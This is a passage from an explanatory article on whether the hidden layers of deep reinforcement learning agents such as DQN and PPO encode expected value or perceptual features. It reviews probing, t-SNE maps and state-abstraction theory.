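# Do deep reinforcement learning agents represent value or perceptual features? The evidence and how to test it

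## What it would mean for an agent to represent value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple numerical units. This lets the agent learn directly from complicated inputs such as video game images. The network's final outputs are easy to interpret because its designers decide what they represent. In one common kind of agent, each output is a prediction of future reward. The designers don't assign meanings to the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output.

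A common interpretation holds that these layers come to group situations by expected reward, so that two situations with similar expected reward produce similar hidden activity even if they look different. This interpretation goes back to a map, published in 2015, of hidden activity in DeepMind's game-playing agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), on Space Invaders. The hidden layers might instead mostly represent the picture, the positions of the objects in it, or the action that the situation calls for. The question is which of these kinds of similarity best accounts for the hidden activity, in which agents and at which layer.

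### Reward, value and two kinds of agent

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions.

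Many good moves pay off only later, so the next reward is a poor guide to action. The value of a state, V, is the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, then follow π]

Here E is the average over everything that chance decides, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three readings of this factor: a preference for early reward, a fixed chance at each step that the task will end, or simply a device that makes learning less noisy. The action value, Q, has the same form but fixes the first action too:

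Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take action a, then follow π]

Value depends on the policy as well as on the state. Jensen illustrates this with a small grid in which the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 for walking off a cliff and loses 1 for any other step. Squares beside the cliff have a low value for an agent that moves at random, because it often falls, but a high value for an agent that moves well. Anyone who asks whether a network represents value therefore has to say which policy's value they mean.

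A value-based agent, such as DQN, learns Q and picks the action with the highest predicted value, apart from some random moves for exploration. A policy-gradient agent, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts its policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) explain in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* that PPO also learns a value function, but only to reduce noise in the policy updates. In an agent that learns both a policy and a value function, the part that chooses actions is called the actor and the part that estimates value is called the critic, and the two may share hidden layers. Echchahed and Castro (2025) treat actor-critic methods as a separate family in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with a value output is therefore not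 necessarily value-based, since PPO usually has one too.

### Inside a deep Q-network

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced a network that estimated future reward from raw pixels, and applied the same design to seven Atari games. A larger version followed in 2015 and became the standard.

The network's input is a stack of the four latest game frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. These 28,224 numbers pass through three convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and computes the same weighted sums at every position. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move in steps of four, each producing a 20 by 20 grid. The second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 that move in steps of two, each producing a 9 by 9 grid. The third has 64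 filters of 3 by 3 that move one step at a time, each producing a 7 by 7 grid. Every unit in the next layer, a fully connected hidden layer of 512 units, receives all 3,136 numbers from these last grids. The readout then computes one output per action as a weighted sum of the 512 units' activities. Atari games have between three and eighteen actions.

In this layout, each unit in the third convolutional layer depends on a patch of screen only 36 pixels wide, less than half the width of the image, so the fully connected layer is the first in which a single unit can encode a quantity that depends on two objects at opposite edges. Here, *representation* means the vector of activity that an input produces in a given hidden layer, so one network has several representations, and they may be organised differently. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*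 (2022) uses the term "representation layer" only for the fully connected layer after the convolutions.

The agent stores its experience as it plays and trains on random batches drawn from that store. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss, the error that training reduces, as:

Loss = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

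The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. θ is the network's weights and θ⁻ is an older copy, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Training moves the prediction for the current state towards the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The loss has no term for the hidden layers, so training changes them only in ways that improve the outputs, and any grouping of states by value would be a by-product.

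DQN clips every reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that the same settings work across games. In experiments on DQN, the "value" that the network learns is therefore a discounted count of scoring events, regardless of how many points each event is worth.

The whole network has about 1.7 million weights. Most of the evidence on the question comes from networks of roughly this size that play Atari games or cross simple mazes. Halvagal and colleagues used a maze network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they call their findings an initial characterisation that still lacks a theory. Others have looked for value in much larger systems. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, and Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied language models with billions of weights in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. These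 results bear on the question less directly. For example, the robot policies learned by imitating demonstrations and never trained on reward.

### Four claims about value

"The agent represents value" can express at least four claims, and evidence for one often leaves the others open.

The weakest claim is that the network's output tracks value. A researcher can check this by comparing the network's predictions with the discounted reward that the agent goes on to collect. Any well-trained value network passes, at least roughly, though DQN tends to overestimate because the maximum in its training target favours predictions that are too high. Passing this test provides almost no evidence about how the network arrives at its predictions.

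A second claim is that value can be decoded from a hidden layer. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict value from the layer's activity and then scored on new states. In the last hidden layer of a DQN, success is almost guaranteed, because each predicted Q is already a weighted sum of that layer's activity and a probe for it can use the same weights as the readout. Decoding is more informative in earlier layers, or in agents whose outputs are not values.

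Even there, decoding can succeed too easily. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that almost any smooth quantity can be linearly decoded from a large enough set of random features. In the paper's simulation, a probe on an untrained network with about 100 units recovered the two quantities underlying the input almost perfectly. A decoding result therefore needs a baseline from untrained or random features. When Zhang and colleagues ran such a baseline for the robot policy Pi0.5, random projections explained 56% of the variation in a value-like target, compared with 74% for their best probe.

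On the common interpretation of DQN, distances in a hidden layer follow value, so states of similar value lie close together and states of different value lie far apart. This is a stronger claim than that value can be decoded from the layer. Value could be perfectly decodable along one direction of a 512-dimensional space while the look of the screen accounted for nearly all the distances. Kutluozen and colleagues measured both how well probes could decode two underlying quantities and how much of the variation in the features those quantities explained. With 1,024 units, probes recovered the quantities equally well from trained and untrained networks. But the quantities accounted for 99% of the variation in the features of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in the untrained network. To support a claim about distances,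 researchers have to compare many pairs of states, usually with similarity matrices, and show that value similarity predicts closeness better than the rival explanations do.

Probes cannot establish the last claim, that the network uses its value information to act. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in practice. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, they gave four robot policies a familiar scene and an instruction to fetch an object other than the usual one. Linear probes accurately identified the newly named object from the policies' hidden activity, but in simulation the robots headed for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

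To show that an agent uses information in its hidden activity, a researcher has to change that activity and observe what the agent then does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for calling a pattern of activity a representation of some property. The pattern must carry information about the property, removing that information must hurt performance, and inserting the pattern where it does not belong must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to neural networks. Insertion is a more specific test than removal, because removing activity can damage a network for reasons unrelated to value. Xu and colleagues tested removal by switching off the 1% of units in a layer on which their value probe relied most. Accuracy on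 a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while switching off random units left it at 74.6%. They still call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units overlap with units whose activity is unusually large.

A DQN does not need V to choose an action. Wang and colleagues define the advantage of an action as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), its value relative to the value of the state. Adding the same amount to every Q in a state changes V but not the choice of action, so the advantages are enough for acting. The differences in value between actions can also be much smaller than V. In a network that Wang and colleagues trained on the game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, and the average gap between the best and second-best action was about 0.04. A layer's activations could therefore vary mostly with V even though the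 choice of action depended on differences hundreds of times smaller. V would still matter for learning, because the training target for each state includes the predicted value of the next one. Researchers testing whether a network uses V should state whether they are testing its role in choosing actions or in learning.

### Value and its rivals on four screens

An invented game shows how the rival explanations make different predictions. A piece of fruit falls one row per step, and a basket, which starts in the middle of the bottom row, can stay put or move one column left or right. Catching a plain fruit earns 4 points and a gold one 8, and the round then ends. The discount factor is 0.5, much lower than in real agents, to keep the arithmetic simple. In screen A, the reward for a plain fruit arrives on the second move, so the value is 0.5 × 4 = 2. In screen C, the reward for a gold fruit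 arrives on the third move, so the value is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Every fruit is only just within reach, so any action other than the best one misses it and is worth 0.

| Screen | Look | Fruit, relative to the basket | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue sky | Plain, two columns left, two rows up | Left | 2 |
| B | Orange sky | Plain, two columns right, two rows up | Right | 2 |
| C | Blue sky | Gold, three columns right, three rows up | Right | 2 |
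| D | Orange sky | Plain, three columns left, three rows up | Left | 1 |

If hidden activity follows value, A, B and C belong together and D stands apart.

A and C look alike, as do B and D, because the sky fills most of the image. Sky colour is a nuisance variable here, meaning that it changes the image but not what the agent should do or expect. Researchers measure perceptual similarity from either pixels or features that a network has learned without reward.

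State variables are the facts that determine what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of objects. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, for which the movements of pedestrians matter but the colour of buildings does not. A layer that encoded state variables would represent all four screens differently, but its representation of A would not change if A's sky were repainted orange. If we compare only positions, A is closest to D and B is closest to C.

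Sorting the screens by best action produces the same two pairs, A with D and B with C, because the best move is left when the fruit is on the left. States that share a best action are policy-equivalent. Separating action from position would require more screens, for instance some with the fruit in the same place and the basket on the other side of the fruit.

Only A and B are equivalent under the structure of the task. They are mirror images, so swapping left and right in both the picture and the controls turns one into the other. Such states are called MDP-equivalent, which means that a symmetry of the task maps one onto the other, and their rewards and transitions match once the actions are relabelled. Halvagal and colleagues give a smaller example, a two-by-two grid with the start and the goal at opposite corners. The other two squares are equivalent once "up" is swapped with "right" and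 "down" with "left".

Elapsed time is an alternative explanation that is easy to overlook. If every fruit starts from the same height, A and B come from the same moment of the round, and C and D from an earlier one. Value often rises as a task nears completion, so a layer that only tracked progress could appear to track value. This problem was especially serious for Zhang and colleagues, because their target for successful robot runs was the discount factor raised to the number of steps left. When they compared only moments from the same task and time step, a probe on Pi0.5 still put about 92% of pairs in the right order. Elapsed time alone can't explain that result, but visible progress still could, since one robot may be closer to finishing than another after the same number of steps.

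"Representing value" could mean representing V, the value of a state, or Q, the value of each action, and screens with equal V can have different Qs. In A, moving left is worth 2 and moving right 0, while in B and C moving left is worth 0 and moving right 2. If a DQN's last hidden layer had identical activity for A and B, the readout would give them identical outputs and the basket would go the wrong way in one of them. The layer's activity for the two screens can therefore be similar but not identical. The distinction also affects learning. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare five ways of treating states as the same, from requiring identical rewards and transitions to requiring only a shared best action. Q-learning, the rule behind DQN, still finds the best policy when the grouped states share their optimal Q for every action, but it can settle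 on a worse policy when they share only the best action.

Researchers can measure how much the rival accounts overlap in a real task. In the maze that Halvagal and colleagues used, 2.4% of all pairs of states were MDP-equivalent and 30% shared a best action. Of the MDP-equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so a network organised purely by the maze's symmetry would show some grouping by action as well. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were MDP-equivalent, so grouping by action is much harder to mistake for grouping by symmetry. Value and symmetry coincided in that maze, so it had no counterpart to screen C, which has the same value as A and B but is not connected to them by any symmetry.

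## Maps of hidden activity and the origin of the claim

The activity of a DQN's last hidden layer has 512 dimensions, too many to plot directly, so researchers compress it into a two-dimensional map, in which each point is one game state, and look at which states end up close together. The 2015 Space Invaders map uses t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). The value interpretation is a claim about distances, but t-SNE discards much of the information about them.

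### How t-SNE draws a map

The algorithm starts from the activity vectors, x₁ to xₙ, of n states. For each state i, it converts the distances to all the other states into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with k running over every state except i

This is the probability of picking state j as a neighbour of i, if the chance of a pick falls with distance along a bell curve of width σᵢ. The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each state should have, and the algorithm finds the width that produces it. Formally, the perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities in bits, so a state with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range. The algorithm then combines the two directions into one similarity per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))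 / 2n, so that all the similarities add up to 1.

Next, it scatters n points, y₁ to yₙ, at random in a plane and computes similarities there too:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, with the sum running over all pairs of different points

This formula comes from Student's t-distribution, the "t" in t-SNE, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can, so no flat map can preserve all the distances. The slower fall-off compensates by letting states that are moderately far apart in the hidden layer sit much further apart on the map, which opens gaps between groups.

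Finally, the algorithm moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Pairs that are too far apart on the map attract each other and pairs that are too close repel, until the points settle. Separating two close neighbours carries a larger penalty than placing two distant states together. If a pair has p = 0.01 but the map gives it q = 0.001, its term adds 0.023 to the total. With the numbers swapped, the term is −0.0023. Placing distant states together does harm only because the q values must add up to 1, so too high a q for one pair leaves less for the others. The finished map is therefore most reliable about close neighbours.

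### What a map does not preserve

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on synthetic data with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size in the plot, because the width σᵢ adapts to the local density. When one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair, the clusters looked equally spaced at low perplexities. A perplexity of 50 gave the right layout with 50 points per cluster, but no setting they tried did so with 200 points per cluster. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions formed striking clumps.

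A map also can't show how strongly the groups in the data are separated, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term in its denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the map stays the same. For example, if states of similar value are 1 apart and states of different value are 2 apart, adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20. They now differ by only 1.5%, but t-SNE would produce the same map.

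The exact construction needs nearly as many dimensions as points, so it does not apply directly to 100,000 states in a 512-unit layer. Bergam and colleagues also review earlier proofs that data with well-separated, roughly spherical clusters produce maps with clusters. It is still unsafe to infer clusters in the data from clusters in the map. A t-SNE map of a hidden layer can suggest which states are close neighbours, but it can't show whether value accounts for most of the distances in the layer.

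### The 2015 map of Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of descending ships and shelters behind orange bunkers. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues let a trained DQN play for two hours of game time, which is about 108,000 states at 15 actions a second. They recorded the activity of its last hidden layer in every state and ran t-SNE on the result. They coloured each point by the network's prediction of V, from dark blue (lowest) to dark red (highest), and added screenshots for some points.

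Mnih and colleagues report that, "as expected", states that look alike tend to lie close together on the map. They "also found instances" in which states that look different but have similar expected reward lie close together. In their description, grouping by appearance is the general tendency, and grouping by value occurs in particular cases. They conclude only that the map is "consistent with the notion" that the network can learn representations that support adaptive behaviour.

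The example screens differ in their bunkers. Mnih and colleagues explain that the bunkers matter little near the end of a level, so the network gives these screens similar values and similar representations. This is some evidence that the layer does not merely copy the image, though it is hard to know how different the screens are without a measure of pixel distance. It does not support value over the other explanations, because if the bunkers hardly matter, two screens that differ only in their bunkers have the same ships, best action and value, and almost the same future. The comparison is like repainting the sky in the fruit game. Isolating value requires pairs such as screens A and C in that game, which have equal value but different object positions and different best actions.

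The same map includes a comparison closer to that kind, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The network predicts high values both for screens full of ships and for almost clear screens, because clearing a level brings up a new full screen. It predicts lower values for partly cleared screens. Yet the full screens lie at the top right of the map and the almost clear ones at the bottom left. Long distances on a t-SNE map mean little, so this does not prove that the two groups are far apart in the hidden layer. But if states from the two groups were regularly each other's closest neighbours in that layer, placing them in opposite corners would greatly increase the error that t-SNE minimizes.

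Mnih and colleagues made another map from the two hours of agent play and 30 minutes of human play. Human and agent states formed similar structures and overlapping clusters, so they concluded that the representation generalises to states produced by a different policy. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the network represents value or perceptual features. A person and an agent playing the same game see many similar screens, and even a network with random weights would tend to place similar screens together. The colours in this map show who was playing, not the predicted value.

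The paper's clearest evidence about value comes from the network's outputs. In one sequence from Pong, the network predicts a value of about 0.7 for every action as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. Once the ball is close, the predicted value of "down", which would miss it, falls to −0.9, while that of "up" stays high. The outputs evidently track value, but this doesn't show how the hidden layers are organised.

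### Why neighbours share a colour

Patches of similar colour on the Space Invaders map can look like a sign that the layer sorts states by value. However, the readout computes the colour from the same activity that determines a point's position. If x is a state's activity in the last hidden layer, the predicted value is V(x) = maxₐ(wₐ·x + bₐ), where wₐ and bₐ are the readout's weights and bias for action a. For any two states it follows that:

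|V(x) − V(x′)| ≤ maxₐ‖wₐ‖ · ‖x − x′‖

So two states with nearly identical activity must have nearly identical predicted values. The size of the readout weights determines how close the values must be, but the inequality holds for every network of this design, including an untrained one. The value interpretation requires the converse, that states with similar values have similar activity. The inequality doesn't imply this, because two states can have the same predicted V and arbitrarily different activity.

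Van der Maaten and Hinton avoided this circularity when they mapped images of handwritten digits. They coloured each point by the digit its image showed. t-SNE was not given these labels, so agreement between colour and position was a real finding. The nearest equivalent for DQN would be to colour each state by the discounted reward the agent went on to collect.

Even with that colouring, a second difficulty would remain, because the game changes gradually during play. Successive inputs to DQN look almost the same because they share three of their four frames. Their values are also close. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accurate value estimate rises by only about 1% from one step to the next when no reward is received. At a perplexity of 30, all of a state's neighbours could come from the same two seconds of uninterrupted play. A map built from such neighbourhoods would vary smoothly in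 appearance, object positions, value and elapsed time, whichever of these the layer mainly encoded.

One could exclude pairs of states from the same stretch of play and count how often a state's nearest neighbours from other games match it in value but not in appearance. Mnih and colleagues give examples but no such count, and they show no map of raw pixels or of an untrained network for comparison. The map has about 108,000 states, so a few striking pairs could turn up under almost any organisation of the layer.

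### From "instances" to a general tendency

Five years later, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the map as evidence for a broader claim in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, an introduction to the field for neuroscientists. They write that supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with correct answers, produces similar representations for images with similar labels, whereas deep reinforcement learning "tends to associate images with similar functional task implications". They illustrate the contrast with two t-SNE maps, one of an image classifier coloured by predicted class and the other the Space Invaders map coloured by predicted value.

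The 2015 paper described a tendency to group states by appearance, with some instances of grouping by value. The review instead describes a tendency to group states by "functional task implications" and omits the observation about appearance. This wording is less specific, because it could equally mean expected reward, the best action or the objects that matter. Elsewhere in the review, Botvinick and colleagues describe function approximation, the general technique of generalising from one state to others, as an attempt to give similar representations to states that require similar actions. That is grouping by policy, which pairs the screens in the fruit game differently from grouping by value.

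The review's other evidence from deep reinforcement learning is a set of synthetic images that strongly activate individual units in the last convolutional layer. In the game Seaquest, one image appears to capture the position of the player's submarine relative to incoming fish. Relative position is useful for predicting reward, but it is a state variable, not a value. Reward does change the weights throughout the network, as the review says, and so makes the features suit the task. But the features could suit the task in that sense even if the distances between states mostly reflected where things are on the screen.

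### Clusters of situations in three Atari games

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) had already studied such maps in more detail in *Graying the black box*. They trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded 120,000 states from each. They reduced the 512 activities to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, then applied t-SNE. They coloured the points by predicted value and also by facts extracted from the game screen, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level. The colours based on the screen do not come from the network's readout, so they avoid the circularity of colouring by predicted value. The researchers could also step through a game and watch the agent's path across the map.

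In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball above the wall. Three neighbouring clusters contained states in which the agent was still digging. These clusters differed in the ball's position and direction, and predicted value rose gradually as the tunnel neared completion. Once the tunnel was open, the agent moved to other clusters, which differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Zahavy and colleagues interpreted this as a hierarchy in space and time, in which each group of clusters corresponds to a phase of play with a clear entry and exit, and the clusters within it correspond to particular arrangements of objects.

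Seaquest provides a better test of whether the layer is organised by value or by something else. The player commands a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and must surface for oxygen, and loses a life by surfacing without a diver. The clusters divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent had collected a diver. Predicted value closely followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies, but collecting a diver did not raise it. With a diver on board, the agent eventually surfaced to refuel, and without one it stayed just below the surface and kept shooting. The map therefore separated states by a fact that affected behaviour but did not increase predicted value, which fits a layer organised by state variables or by the choice of action better than one organised by value alone.

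One Breakout cluster arose from an emulator bug that lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, like those of the other tunnel states, and Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the representation depends on the dynamics of the game "and not only on the pixels". The high values suggest that the network had learned what follows from the bug. But the states formed their own cluster instead of joining others of similar value, and a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks unusual, so the example doesn't rule out grouping by appearance.

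Zahavy, Baram and Mannor extended the analysis in 2017. In Pacman, the clusters differed in predicted value and in the number of bricks left to collect, and the states within a cluster shared a pattern of bricks and a location in the maze. In one case, the form of the input seems to have mattered more than value. At the start of a game, DQN fills the missing earlier frames of its input with zeros. These opening states formed their own small zones, and the network predicted their values incorrectly.

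The extended study also replaced hand-drawn clusters with automatic ones. The clustering algorithm received each state's two map coordinates and the network's value estimate, so states in the same cluster have similar values partly because of the method. It also used the states just before and after each one, which favours clusters that are continuous in time. The related paper *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) used the same three inputs and still found the clusters to be "highly spatially located". In Pacman, for example, the average image of a cluster showed where in the maze the agent was.

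### Procedurally generated levels

Every level of an Atari game uses much the same scenery, so two states that present the same situation usually look alike. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, argue that the earlier maps therefore could not show whether states were grouped by pixels or by meaning. They read those maps as showing that states with similar pixels tend to cluster together. They did not measure this on the old data, but it agrees with the tendency Mnih and colleagues expected and found.

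To break the link between situation and appearance, they trained PPO agents on four games from Procgen, which generates a new layout for each level. They applied t-SNE to an ordinary PPO agent's features for about 25,000 states from the game CoinRun, and the features spread out without forming clear clusters. They also applied t-SNE to a modified agent's features and found that either halving the number of states or changing the random seed drastically changed the map.

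The modified agent has an extra module with two parts. One compresses the features to two dimensions while preserving the similarities between pairs of states, and the other assigns each state to one of eight clusters. The cluster label feeds back into the agent's policy. In the game Ninja, in which the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, one cluster contained states in which the agent walked along a ledge before jumping to a higher one, even though the layouts differed. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and rated their agreement with several statements, including one that each cluster consistently showed the same skill. Mean ratings for the three games in this test ranged from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5.

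The results suggest that PPO features can group situations across different scenery, but the clusters are partly a product of the method that detects them. The module trains together with the agent, and Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal explain that it makes the clusters denser in the agent's own features as well as on the map. The ordinary agent's map showed no clear clusters. The study also did not compare the ratings with ratings of clips sorted by pixels or at random.

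The study describes its clusters as skills, which is closer to grouping states by action than by value, and it does not compare them with the critic's value estimates. In Ninja, states in which the agent approached the rewarded mushroom at the right-hand edge formed one cluster. In one episode, the right-hand wall, which normally accompanies reward, was visible but the mushroom was not. The agent paced back and forth, and its states stayed in that cluster. Without the critic's estimates, one can't tell whether the states clustered because the agent expected reward, because it was carrying out the same behaviour or because it saw the wall.

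### Order before the policy has learned anything

Drawing the same map for a network that has not yet trained on reward can show what reward contributes to the map. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) did this in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object. Their agents were actor-critics with shared hidden layers. Some received the camera image directly, and others received a code from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned without reward from 10,000 images collected by an agent that moved at random.

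The researchers recorded hidden activity during three successful attempts, projected it to three dimensions with PCA and coloured each point by the reward received at that step. After training, both kinds of agent placed states with similar reward near one another. But the policy network that received the compressed codes was similarly ordered when its weights were still random. This held for four ways of setting the random weights. A layer can therefore look organised by reward even if reward has never influenced it.

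The task offers a likely explanation. Until the arm succeeds, the reward depends on how close the gripper is to the object, and that distance is visible in the image. A code that captures the main ways the images vary will probably capture the gripper's position, and so will also correlate with reward. In a successful attempt, the gripper also tends to approach the object over time, so position, elapsed time and reward are all related. The plots also contain no more than 120 points, because each attempt lasts at most 40 actions.

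Unlike the DQN map, these plots use PCA instead of t-SNE and show immediate reward instead of predicted value, and their agents are not value-based. The autoencoder had also already trained on images before policy learning began. The untrained network that received raw images showed no comparable order. In the easier version of the task, where the object always lay in the same place, order emerged in that network between 5,000 and 10,000 episodes, at about the time the agent began to succeed. This suggests that, for an agent that learns directly from pixels, as DQN does, training on reward did organise the hidden layer. It is unclear how much of the Space Invaders map came from such training, but running the same 108,000 states through a DQN with random weights would allow a direct comparison.

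## What theory predicts that value learning does to features

A DQN's last hidden layer affects the predictions only through the readout, which is linear. If φ(s) is the layer's activity in state s, also called the state's features, and wₐ holds the readout weights for action a, then

Q(s, a) = wₐ · φ(s)

apart from a constant bias for each action. From this equation one can work out which properties of the layer the training loss depends on and how each update changes the features.

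### What a linear readout requires

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) gives the condition for predicting values perfectly. If each row of a matrix holds one state's features, the list of true values must be a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. The condition doesn't involve the distances between rows.

A network can predict value perfectly even when distances in its hidden layer mostly reflect something other than value. For example, a layer with two units and a single readout vector w = (1, 0) might represent three states as (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1.2, 0). Their predicted values are then 1, 1 and 1.2, which we can assume are the true values. The first two states have equal value but lie 5 apart, while the first state's nearest neighbour is the third, which has a different value and is only 0.2 away.

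DQN's last hidden layer has much more room for information that doesn't affect its value predictions. The layer has 512 dimensions and one readout vector per action. With at most 18 actions, these vectors span at most 18 dimensions. Changing the features in any direction perpendicular to all the readout vectors leaves every prediction the same, so the predictions leave at least 494 dimensions unconstrained. The choice of action depends only on differences between readout vectors, which span at most 17 dimensions.

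The 494 unconstrained dimensions might be almost constant across states, or they might account for nearly all the distance between states, and their number doesn't determine which. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes one extreme, a "value-as-feature" representation whose only feature is V itself, with a readout weight of 1. Distances in that layer equal differences in value. At the other extreme, a layer could keep a full copy of the screen along with the few directions the readout needs, and it would have the same loss.

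### Which states can share features

Theories of state abstraction address which states a layer could treat as identical without harm. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) arranged the five rules that Walsh and colleagues compare into a hierarchy. The table applies each rule to the four screens of the fruit game. The basket must go left in A and D and right in B and C. A, B and C are worth 2, and D is worth 1.

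| Merged states must share | Screens merged | Keeps V? | Keeps the best action? | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | None | Yes | Yes | Finds the best policy |
| Q for every action, under every policy | None | Yes | Yes | Finds the best policy |
| Optimal Q for every action | B with C | Yes | Yes | Finds the best policy |
| Best action and its value | B with C | Yes | Yes | May never settle, but its preferred actions are optimal |
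| Best action | A with D, B with C | No | Yes | Can settle on a worse policy |

B and C merge on the third rung because the gold fruit's longer delay exactly offsets its larger reward. In both screens, moving right is worth 2 and any other action is worth 0. They don't merge on the second rung because, if an agent makes each later move correctly only half the time, moving right is worth 1 in B but 0.5 in C, which needs one more correct move than B.

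Merging A with D shows the risk of grouping states only by their best move. The basket should go left in both, so the merged state still determines the right move. But it has no single value, so an earlier choice between heading for A and heading for D would look like a tie, although A is worth twice as much. Walsh and colleagues report that planning can also fail for similar reasons, while methods that search for a policy directly may still work. A policy-gradient agent could therefore work with coarser features than a value-based one.

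The ladder does not include merging states that share only V. A separate critic's last hidden layer could discard everything except V, but a DQN's can't, because A and B need different actions. If the DQN's layer grouped states only by Q, B and C would have identical features despite their different skies and fruit positions.

Walsh and colleagues also give a grid world in which each looser rule discards another variable. Each state has coordinates X and Y, a colour, and a counter that the agent can increase, always with a penalty. Merging states by optimal Q keeps X, Y and the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for a useless action. Merging by best action and value drops the colour, and merging by best action alone keeps only X.

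If a value network's predictions equal the optimal Q, then any two states with the same features must have the same optimal Q for every action. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes this property as a by-product of training the network end to end. States with the same optimal Q can still have different features. The paper also shows that in an MDP, features that retain enough information to reconstruct the full observation satisfy all of its conditions, including this one, so a layer that copies the screen also counts as an abstraction that preserves Q.

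Exact merging is of limited use in practice because it has nothing to merge in an environment where no two situations are alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point this out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* and study approximate rules instead. A network merges states approximately when it places them close together.

Researchers who want a particular arrangement of states usually add a loss for it. Echchahed and Castro review metric-based methods, which train the distances between features to match a chosen measure of similarity between states. Other methods train the features to predict what happens next. Ni and colleagues prove that if features support the optimal Q and also predict the next state's features, they must contain the expected reward, which moves them up to the first rung. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025)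 gives a related bound, in which small errors in predicted rewards and next features guarantee a small error in value. DQN adds neither a loss for matching similarities nor one for predicting what happens next.

### Bisimulation and symmetry

The first rung has a formal version called bisimulation. Halvagal and colleagues define two states s and t as bisimilar if, for every action a,

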